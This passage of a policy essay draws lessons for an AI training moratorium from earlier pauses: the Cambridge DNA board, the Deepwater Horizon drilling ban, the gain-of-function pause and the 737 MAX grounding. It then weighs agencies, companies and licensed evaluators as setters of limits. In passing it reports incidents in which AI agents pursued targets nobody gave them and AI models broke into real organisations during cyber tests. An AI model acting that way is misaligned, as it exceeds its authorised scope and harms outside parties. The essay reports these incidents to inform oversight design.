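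Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took about four. Its members met twice a week and heard arguments from both sides. In December they agreed that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Wald had lost the argument, so his praise suggests that the procedure was fair.

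The council passed the board's proposals as an ordinance in February 1977. The city's rules went beyond NIH's by requiring safety training for workers and seats for laboratory technicians on the research oversight committees, according to the National Library of Medicine. Accounts of the moratorium's length differ. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes three months plus a three-month extension, and another Crimson article describes six months that stretched into nine. The council's two votes were seven months apart.

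### The drilling ban that a judge suspended

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. President Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to recommend new safety measures. Salazar published his report on 27 May. The next day he suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 already under way. An official notice two days later defined "deepwater" as more than 500 feet.

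Salazar had clear legal authority. The federal law on offshore drilling lets the secretary suspend an operation that threatens serious harm to people, property or the environment.

The trouble began when the report's summary claimed that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". They had reviewed 22 safety measures, such as better blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency), but nobody had asked them to review the six-month ban. Eight of the experts the department consulted, including five of these seven, had expected something narrower and publicly opposed the ban.

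The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the error to edits made on the night of 26 May. Interior's draft, sent to the White House at 11:38 p.m., discussed the ban on one page and the peer review on the next. At 2:13 a.m. a White House aide sent back a version that put the peer review directly after the ban. Officials said this was an accident of rushed editing, and most of the experts quoted in the investigation were willing to believe them. Salazar apologised to the experts in person.

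Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies ships to the drilling industry, sued on 7 June. Just 15 days later Judge Martin Feldman suspended the ban in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). He accepted that a secretary could halt drilling, but found that this one had probably acted arbitrarily:

- The report discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the ban began at 500.
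- The report did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered a milder measure, such as suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He also counted lost jobs against the ban, along with the likelihood that drilling rigs would move abroad.

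Defenders of the ban thought Feldman had the comparison backwards. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, a lawyer for the environmental group said that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the whole fleet until it knew why. The Center for Progressive Reform complained in *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) that Feldman had ignored the emergency and paid little attention to Congress's wish that drilling stop when it endangers the environment. Both complaints are reasonable. At the time, nobody fully knew why the rig had failed, so nobody could say whether the others had the same fault, and Feldman held that uncertainty against the government.

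An appeals court refused on 8 July to restore the ban, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later Salazar issued a replacement ban, which gave fuller reasons and was defined by the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth of the water. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for issuing the replacement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). An appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new ban.

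By then Salazar had already lifted the replacement ban, in October 2010, several weeks early. But companies still needed permits under tougher safety rules, and the first permit for a deepwater well of the kind he had banned came only at the end of February 2011, more than four months after the legal ban ended.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments make a virus more harmful or help it spread, so scientists can learn how a pandemic might start. Two studies of bird flu caused alarm in 2011, and a series of safety failures at government laboratories followed.

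On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new federal funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

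The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take less than a year. They allowed six months for advice from the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and three months to write the policy. The board first recommended how to design a study of risks and benefits, which the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific carried out. The board then drafted recommendations on how to judge proposed experiments, according to its January minutes (NSABB, 2016).

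The board published its final report in May 2016, after 19 months. Officials then needed another 19 months to turn it into a policy. NIH resumed funding on 19 December 2017, the day the health department published its new review framework. The whole process took more than four times as long as planned.

The framework required an independent panel to assess the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of a proposed experiment before the health department considered funding it (BioCentury, *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research*, 2017). But the department did not publish the panel's assessments, and no other federal agency set up such a process.

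People still dispute what the pause covered. In one NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have stopped the project. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment added no new ability. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside the pause. Any rule based on an expected result is open to this kind of dispute, and AI capability limits would have the same problem if developers had to predict a model's abilities before training it.

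The arguments over gain-of-function research eventually led to a stricter policy. In July 2026 the White House permanently barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Proposals that might fall into this category must go to a new independent review body, which should normally give advice within 90 days. Meanwhile an earlier suspension continues until agencies write their guidance and set up the reviews, so the end of the pause again depends on the government finishing its own work.

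### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

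The FAA's order grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and parked hundreds of them. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on deployment that still allowed training.

Congress had told the FAA to delegate some certification work to manufacturers, so some Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the agency's behalf. Critics call this arrangement a conflict of interest. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The chairman, Peter DeFazio, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died", according to Good Morning America.

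An international panel of aviation regulators had already found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge it independently. That finding gives some support to the report, which might otherwise seem partisan because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it.

Delegation was only part of the failure, so moving all the checks back into the FAA wouldn't have fixed everything. Investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

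To end the grounding, Boeing had to correct specific faults. It changed the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how strongly it could push the nose down. The FAA published the proposed changes for public comment in August 2020, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft in September. He lifted the grounding on 18 November. Before carrying passengers again, airlines had to install the new software, alter some wiring and train their pilots in a simulator. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and began issuing the certificates itself.

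Other countries decided for themselves when the aircraft could fly again. European regulators reviewed the changes separately and cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not fly it with passengers again until January 2023.

### Drafting a ban that survives in court

The Interior Department had an explicit power to suspend drilling and still lost in court within a month. An agency that ordered an AI moratorium would have to explain why the limit was 10^26 operations and not 10^25, why the order covered developers with clean records, and why a narrower order would not be enough. It should write down its answers before issuing the order, because judges usually ignore reasons that officials think of afterwards.

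Feldman applied a statute that requires agencies, but not Congress, to justify their choices in this way. That is another reason for Congress to write the ban, the first limit and any schedule of cuts into the law itself.

The Cambridge City Council kept its ordinance up to date by adopting the NIH guidelines together with "any amendment thereof", so it did not have to rewrite the law whenever scientists learned something new. An AI law could adopt a technical body's testing methods in the same way. But that body could then weaken the law without a vote by changing its methods, which is a serious risk if it depends on the industry.

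A general moratorium is also easier to defend when everyone it covers has the same fault. Every 737 MAX had the same software, whereas nobody had shown that the 33 rigs stopped after the Deepwater Horizon disaster shared whatever had failed there. The Hugging Face attack could be read either way. The badly secured test environment was OpenAI's own problem, but if agents trained with reinforcement learning tend to pursue targets that nobody gave them, the danger extends to every frontier developer. Amodei's admission that milder incidents had occurred at other companies supports the broader reading. A government that wanted a general moratorium would do well to collect reports of those incidents first.

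### What gave the authorities leverage

The federal government could stop these activities because it already controlled something they depended on. NIH paid for the research, Interior leased out the seabed, and airliners need the FAA's approval to carry passengers. The government has no such control over frontier developers, which train models with private money and don't need federal permission.

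Gain-of-function policy shows how far a government can restrict research through funding conditions. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where compliance with a funding pause is voluntary. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is meant to close part of this gap by requiring institutions that take federal money for life sciences to report their relevant privately funded work too. Institutions that take none may lose the chance of future grants if they lack proper oversight. But according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The government would surely also need a law to impose a moratorium on AI companies worth a trillion dollars.

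Scientists observed the moratorium proposed in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, although its signatories initially could not compel most of them to. But the signatories included leading researchers, and other scientists could expect NIH to adopt whatever rules came out of the process. AI developers have no equivalent reason to expect that a voluntary pause will become binding on their rivals.

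### Keeping expert advice apart from the decision

If Interior had asked its seven experts which ban they would support, it might have issued a narrower order and had a much better case. Instead, their public protest helped the company suing the government. A simple precaution would be to show outside experts the final text before it is released and let them publish their own signed conclusions, separate from the official decision.

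Cambridge sensibly had a board of laypeople decide whether the city should accept the risk, and the board took most of its technical rules from NIH. For AI, a similar board could consider how much risk the public should bear in return for faster progress, while specialists designed the tests. Its members would need time, because even a dispute about one type of laboratory took the Cambridge board four months.

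The 737 MAX case shows that having experts is not enough if managers can quietly overrule them. A moratorium law could require the agency to publish its technical staff's objections whenever it lets a developer resume training against their advice. Officials could still allow the training, but they would have to defend their decision before any accident happened.

### Restart conditions and who controls them

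Boeing could work towards ending the grounding of its planes because it knew which faults to fix, but virologists could only wait for officials to write the policy that would end their pause. Those officials lost little by being late. The AI pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would work like the virologists' pause, since it would last until a new agency had its rules ready. If that agency overran its schedule as badly as those officials did, a pause planned for one year would last more than four.

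A deadline with a default would give officials a reason to hurry. For instance, the law could set interim tests that apply automatically if the agency misses its date, and developers that passed them could resume training. The interim tests would have to be strict, or developers would have an incentive to delay the final ones.

A restart condition like Boeing's also requires knowing what went wrong. Investigators had flight recorders and two crashes with the same cause. A moratorium on more capable AI would respond partly to harms that have not happened yet, as the 1974 letter did, and no one can list the fixes those harms would require. The best available equivalent is probably the NIH's 1976 approach, which required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments and relaxed the rules as evidence came in.

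### Where AI is different

Regulators in these cases had a manageable number of things to watch: 14 institutions, 33 rigs and one model of aircraft. Frontier AI looks similar for now, with a few companies and some very large data centres. But oil rigs and passenger flights can't be hidden, whereas a developer might eventually be able to hide a training run by splitting it across many small sites.

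The pace of change is a bigger difference. Building a 737 MAX took about as many parts after the 20-month grounding as before it. If AI training becomes three times more efficient each year, developers would need only about a sixth of the computation to train an equally capable model after 20 months, and about 1/32 after 38 months, the length of the gain-of-function pause. If a government took that long to write its rules, a fixed compute limit would have lost most of its effect by the time they were finished.

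Biologists could also study the risks of the dangerous experiments while these were on hold, by testing weakened bacteria in secure laboratories. AI researchers can do much safety work on existing models, but some abilities may appear only in larger ones. A complete ban on larger runs would therefore prevent some of the research needed to decide when to lift it.

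## Should agencies, companies or independent bodies write the technical limits?

Writing and applying a moratorium's technical limits involves seven tasks, and a law could give each one to a different body. Suppose Congress wanted to stop developers from training models that are too good at hacking.

| Task | In this example | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | How likely a model may be to help someone black out a city | The right to decide for the public |
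| Choosing the metric | Success at breaking into copies of real networks | Technical knowledge |
| Setting the number | Training must stop if more than 5 per cent of attempts succeed | Technical knowledge, and a view on how cautious to be |
| Writing the test method | Which networks, how many attempts, which tools the model gets | Detailed technical knowledge |
| Running the tests | Evaluators try the model in a sealed environment | Skill, access and independence |
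| Ordering the stop | An official forbids further training | Legal authority |
| Approving the restart | Someone confirms that the new safeguards work | Independence and legal authority |

Nuclear regulation shows how these tasks connect. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of sudden death in an accident. Engineers can't test a reactor against that goal directly, so the commission also uses a technical target that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Plant owners calculate this frequency for their own reactors, and the commission checks their work.

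Evaluators can measure how often an AI model breaks into a test network, but nobody has an accepted way to convert that rate into a yearly chance of a blackout. Whoever sets a limit on the rate, such as 5 per cent, is therefore also implicitly deciding how much risk the public will bear.

The AI companies' own proposals leave much of this work undone. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government do so. It adds that OpenAI's plan depends on thresholds and assessment bodies that mostly don't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to create many of them.

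### The case for a public agency

A public agency doesn't sell models, answers to elected officials and has to defend its decisions in court. It can also require every developer to report incidents, so it could notice patterns that no single company would see.

Belfield describes how such an agency might come to control training. Developers would first have to tell it about their largest planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually they might need the agency's approval before starting, as people already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs carefully.

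The usual objection to agencies writing the limits is that officials know too little, but testing the best models takes less expertise than building them, and an agency can compel companies to explain what they have built. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's plan, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He nevertheless concludes that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

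An agency with the power to stop training should have to publish its test method before using that power, except in a real emergency. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Trump's executive order that month told several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. The Fable 5 order came ten days later, before anyone had agreed on a standard. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that talks between Anthropic and the administration turned to a common technical framework for judging ways around a model's safeguards only after the Fable 5 order.

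A second worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this idea to Amodei's pacing plan and traces it to the economist George Stigler. One of Stigler's examples in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) was a technical limit, the maximum weight of a truck, which was supposedly set to protect roads. In the early 1930s, American states tended to set higher weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, and lower ones where railways had more to lose from competition from trucks.

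AI law also shows signs of industry influence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that state AI bills close to existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. That might be industry capture, or legislators might have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Either way, letting companies write the rules themselves would do little to reduce their influence.

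A single national regulator looks safer than separate state regulators, because frontier developers who could choose which state supervised them would probably choose a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares federal and state supervisors, who by law take turns examining certain American banks. Under the same rules, federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More lenient state supervision was associated with more bank failures.

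Political abuse is the most serious objection to a public agency. A court has already found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and the power to halt a training run would give officials a much stronger way to punish a company. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with protection against favouritism.

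Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out several such protections that Congress could combine. Congress could require an agency to ask a court for every remedy and to hold models of equal ability to the same standard. It could also allow the agency to act only on a specific violation, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on the agency's own view of the risk.

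The last of these protections goes too far for a moratorium, because an agency that may not form its own view could not correct even an obvious mistake by an evaluator. Equal treatment and a quick court hearing would guard against favouritism without this problem, provided a judge and rival companies could see enough of the test results to compare them. That would be difficult if the whole process were classified.

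### The case for the companies and independent experts

The companies know the most about the models. They can see what happens during a run, have tried many tests that didn't work, and employ most of the people who could write a good test. The 2023 pause letter relied on this knowledge when it asked laboratories to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. OpenAI's chief scientist, rather than a government official, suggested using perplexity to cap a model's intelligence.

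Companies can also act sooner than Congress. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that because laws take time and AI is moving quickly, companies should set standards together while legislators work, and embedded evaluators should check compliance.

Experience with voluntary rules gives this position some support. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant ones could take up "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest dangers weren't on the list at all. The figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement. Still, Congress might leave a bad list in place for years, while a company can correct one in weeks.

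The obvious objection to letting companies write the limits is that they have a financial interest in the result. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company can bend a limit in its own favour without lying, by sincerely preferring the metric on which its own models look safe. OpenAI's perplexity cap, for example, would have allowed much of OpenAI's own past progress. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the measure for that reason, but an outsider can't rule it out, and the public would have to trust the limit anyway.

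Independent experts can be the right people to write the technical limits if they have the final say. If they only advise, their objections can be overruled. They also need some income that doesn't come from the companies, and the freedom to publish their disagreement.

A voluntary standard also doesn't bind a company that refuses to join, even if experts write it. According to Diario TI's summary, Amodei himself argued in November that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He now wants a qualified agency to set the capability thresholds.

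### When rivals agree on limits among themselves

Antitrust law may prevent the companies from agreeing on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. But courts condemn a few kinds, including bare agreements to produce less, without considering the companies' reasons.

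Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause could fall into that category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety motive might not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

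A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. Felstead thinks the single-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which each company signs a separate contract with the auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The most awkward problem he raises is that the commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

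Softer forms of pacing have the same problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes capability checkpoints, under which a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass agreed alignment checks before its developer continued work on it. The law firm thinks a court would view rivals more favorably if they jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables. However, that arrangement wouldn't produce a common limit.

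Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* that on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. A defendant that loses such a case pays three times the damage. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's position.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but antitrust officials of both parties are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley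 and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating information sharing with limits on development. A 2014 federal policy statement already reassures companies exchanging technical details of cyber threats. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, but those talks seem to have been about cooperation, not a general slowdown. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described, neither the statement nor the proposal would protect an agreement to cap training.

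Sceptics have good reason to be wary of letting companies write the limits. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, points to the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement made their cars dirtier than they could have been. If AI developers were free to make similar agreements, they might choose a cap that none of them expected to reach, or safeguards cheaper than the best they could provide.

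A statute would mostly solve the problem, as Felstead says, and the companies could still contribute their knowledge. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The companies could therefore draft a limit and ask Congress or an agency to adopt it.

A private association writes the National Electrical Code, and many American states and cities adopt it as law. In 1980 steel companies learned that the association might approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, which would compete with their steel tubing. They recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this scheme. An AI standards body with open membership and a simple vote would be just as easy to pack,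 and far more would be at stake in each vote.

### The case for licensed private bodies

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose combining private knowledge with public control. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

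Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures and agencies lack the expertise to turn public demands into detailed technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change a test without a long public procedure. Several bodies working separately might also find dangers that a single agency would miss. In his June essay, Amodei accepts testing either by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

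The plan works best when the government can measure the outcome. If it sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, officials can count accidents and punish a private regulator whose customers' cars crash too often. Catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose one licensed body supervises five developers and keeps each one's chance of causing a disaster at 0.1 per cent a year. It has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.999^50). A careless body that allows ten times the risk still has a 60 per cent chance of an equally clean record, so the government could easily license it for a decade.

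Officials would have to judge these bodies by smaller signs, such as near misses and whether their tests detect faults the government has planted. This is workable, but it requires officials who understand the tests well enough to recognize a bad one. The private system therefore reduces the government's technical work, but the government still needs a skilled agency.

The market would also be very small. A licensed body might have three to five possible customers, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income or more. Competition might then push standards down, because a developer can threaten to leave. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, but that threat is weak if the government has only two or three bodies to choose from and closing one would leave nobody to test the models.

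Anthropic's framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, although Anthropic admits that a mature group of such evaluators does not exist yet. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, then publish its own assessment. It could criticise the developer freely as long as it kept trade secrets and security matters confidential. Anthropic suggests that a government evaluation service might later supplement or replace these evaluators.

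### Who pays the auditor?

Private testing goes wrong most predictably when the company under test chooses and pays the tester. In the notorious case of credit ratings, banks paid rating agencies to assess the mortgage securities the banks were selling. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices explains some of those downgrades, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the payments influenced the ratings.

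Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent.

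For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a good result.

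The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show which change mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a model's willingness to deceive people. But every part of the package has a plausible equivalent in AI. Anthropic proposes pooled funding, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at the companies they assess. It also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

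Who chooses the evaluator affects how likely a dangerous model is to pass. Suppose there are five evaluators, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If an agency picks one at random, the model passes 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can consult all five and hire the most lenient, the model passes 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If the agency picks two and requires both to approve the model, the figure falls to 4 per cent. In practice, a second evaluator would help less, because evaluators use similar methods and would make some of the same mistakes.

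Anthropic's framework presents most of these protections as options for governments to explore, but it makes engaging an evaluator a firm duty. If Congress acted in a hurry, it might pass only that duty and create the kind of market Gujarat had before the experiment. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to pay into a common fund from the start and letting the agency choose the evaluator.

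Random assignment shouldn't replace officials' judgement everywhere. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists doubled the number of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Pollution barely changed. They estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much, because the officials chose the worst plants. An AI agency should be free to send more evaluators wherever it suspects trouble, even if it chooses the individual evaluators by lot.

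### Tests that reached real companies

A tester must also be able to contain the model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the end of August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

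These incidents suggest that more testing is not always safer. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has to test the model with realistic tools and some of its safeguards switched off. If the test network has an unnoticed connection to the internet, the test can become a real attack. Each extra testing body adds another place where this can happen and where someone might steal the model.

Keeping the tests inside the companies wouldn't solve the problem, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment. A public agency could make the same mistake. Licensing the test facility separately from the people who design the tests would be more useful. Inspectors could check the facility's connections before any model was brought in, and a few well-protected sites could serve every evaluator. Anthropic would already require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity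 of their access, but such a general duty is hard to enforce until somebody specifies what a test network must do to meet it.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Expertise can't settle how much danger the public should accept in return for faster progress. Two scientists might agree that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to start it. People who want legislators to decide argue that everyone would bear the risk, so their representatives should choose how much to accept. Amodei agrees at least in part, writing in his September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

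*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Casar that would have Congress make the most important choice itself. Even if the bill's definition of superintelligence is flawed, voters would know whom to blame for that choice, whereas they could not easily vote out someone who writes a test method.

Legislators may understand too little about AI to choose a sensible FLOP limit, but Congress could state the acceptable risk in ordinary language and leave the metric and test method to specialists. The harder problem is that experts disagree enormously about the risk itself. If their estimates for the same run range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, regulators won't know whether to stop it under a legal maximum of 1 in 10,000.

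Congress could still decide what happens in case of doubt. It could require a developer to convince a majority of independent assessors before training continued, or require the government to convince a majority before training was stopped. Legislators routinely make such choices about who should bear the risk of a mistake. A criminal conviction, for example, requires much stronger proof than winning a lawsuit over money.

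A citizens' panel could advise on this choice. Organisers usually select members by lot, let them hear specialists from every side, and give them time to discuss what they heard. Ireland used this method on abortion, with a panel of 99 citizens and a judge. Their recommendations led to a referendum in 2018, in which 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. The Cambridge board on DNA research had already shown that people without scientific training can handle a technical dispute.

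The organisers of a panel can influence it by choosing the speakers, though. Letting opposing sides choose their own experts would solve much of this problem. The panel's members also answer to nobody, which is a good reason to let them recommend an acceptable risk but leave the binding decision to Congress. A panel is too slow for an emergency, so it would have to do its work before the government needed to order a stop.

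### Precise rules or broad principles?

However the tasks are divided, somebody has to decide how exact the limits should be. A limit can be a precise rule, such as "Do not train above 10^26 operations", or a broad standard, such as "Do not train a model without adequate safeguards", which somebody must interpret each time. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules cost more to write, while broad standards cost more to apply. A precise rule is therefore worth writing when many people do the same thing often, as with speed limits.

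By this reasoning, frontier training looks more suitable for broad standards, because only a few companies do it and each run is different. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and several colleagues, recommends that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach would avoid writing a poor test into law, but it would also give the regulator a great deal of discretion in the early years, when it had the least experience and the fewest precedents to restrain it.

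A company can also comply with a broad duty while doing very little, if it writes its own safety plan and then certifies that it has followed the plan. thezvi suspects that a determined company could game any risk report requirement. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy. The reason may be innocent, since lawyers write cautiously when there are penalties.

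A moratorium needs a precise rule for what it forbids, so that developers know beforehand whether a run is legal. Licensed evaluators and company staff could contribute evidence in public whenever the agency adjusted the numerical limit. The decision to let one developer restart could rest on a broader standard, because officials would by then have a specific model, its safeguards and the evaluators' results to examine. They could explain in writing why the safeguards were or weren't enough.

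## How do existing AI rules divide the work between government, companies and outside experts?

Most existing rules let each AI company decide how much danger is acceptable and test its own models. Governments require the company to report what it does and may fine it for breaking its promises. Outside experts usually see what the company agrees to show them. The European Union gives officials more power, but only over models on the market.

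| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The law sets a compute threshold; developers set their own risk limits | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Normally the developer; the Commission pays for its own tests | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The law sets a compute threshold; developers set their own risk limits | The developer | The developer | The attorney general, who can seek fines |
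| California's SB 813 | Nobody | A private verifier, if a company hires one | The company may pay | Nobody under this law |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor or evaluator the company works with | Not specified | The company |
| US and UK government testers | Nobody | Government staff | Taxpayers | The developer |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Nobody | Four outside organisations | Varies; one takes no payment | OpenAI |

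### The European threshold and the code behind it

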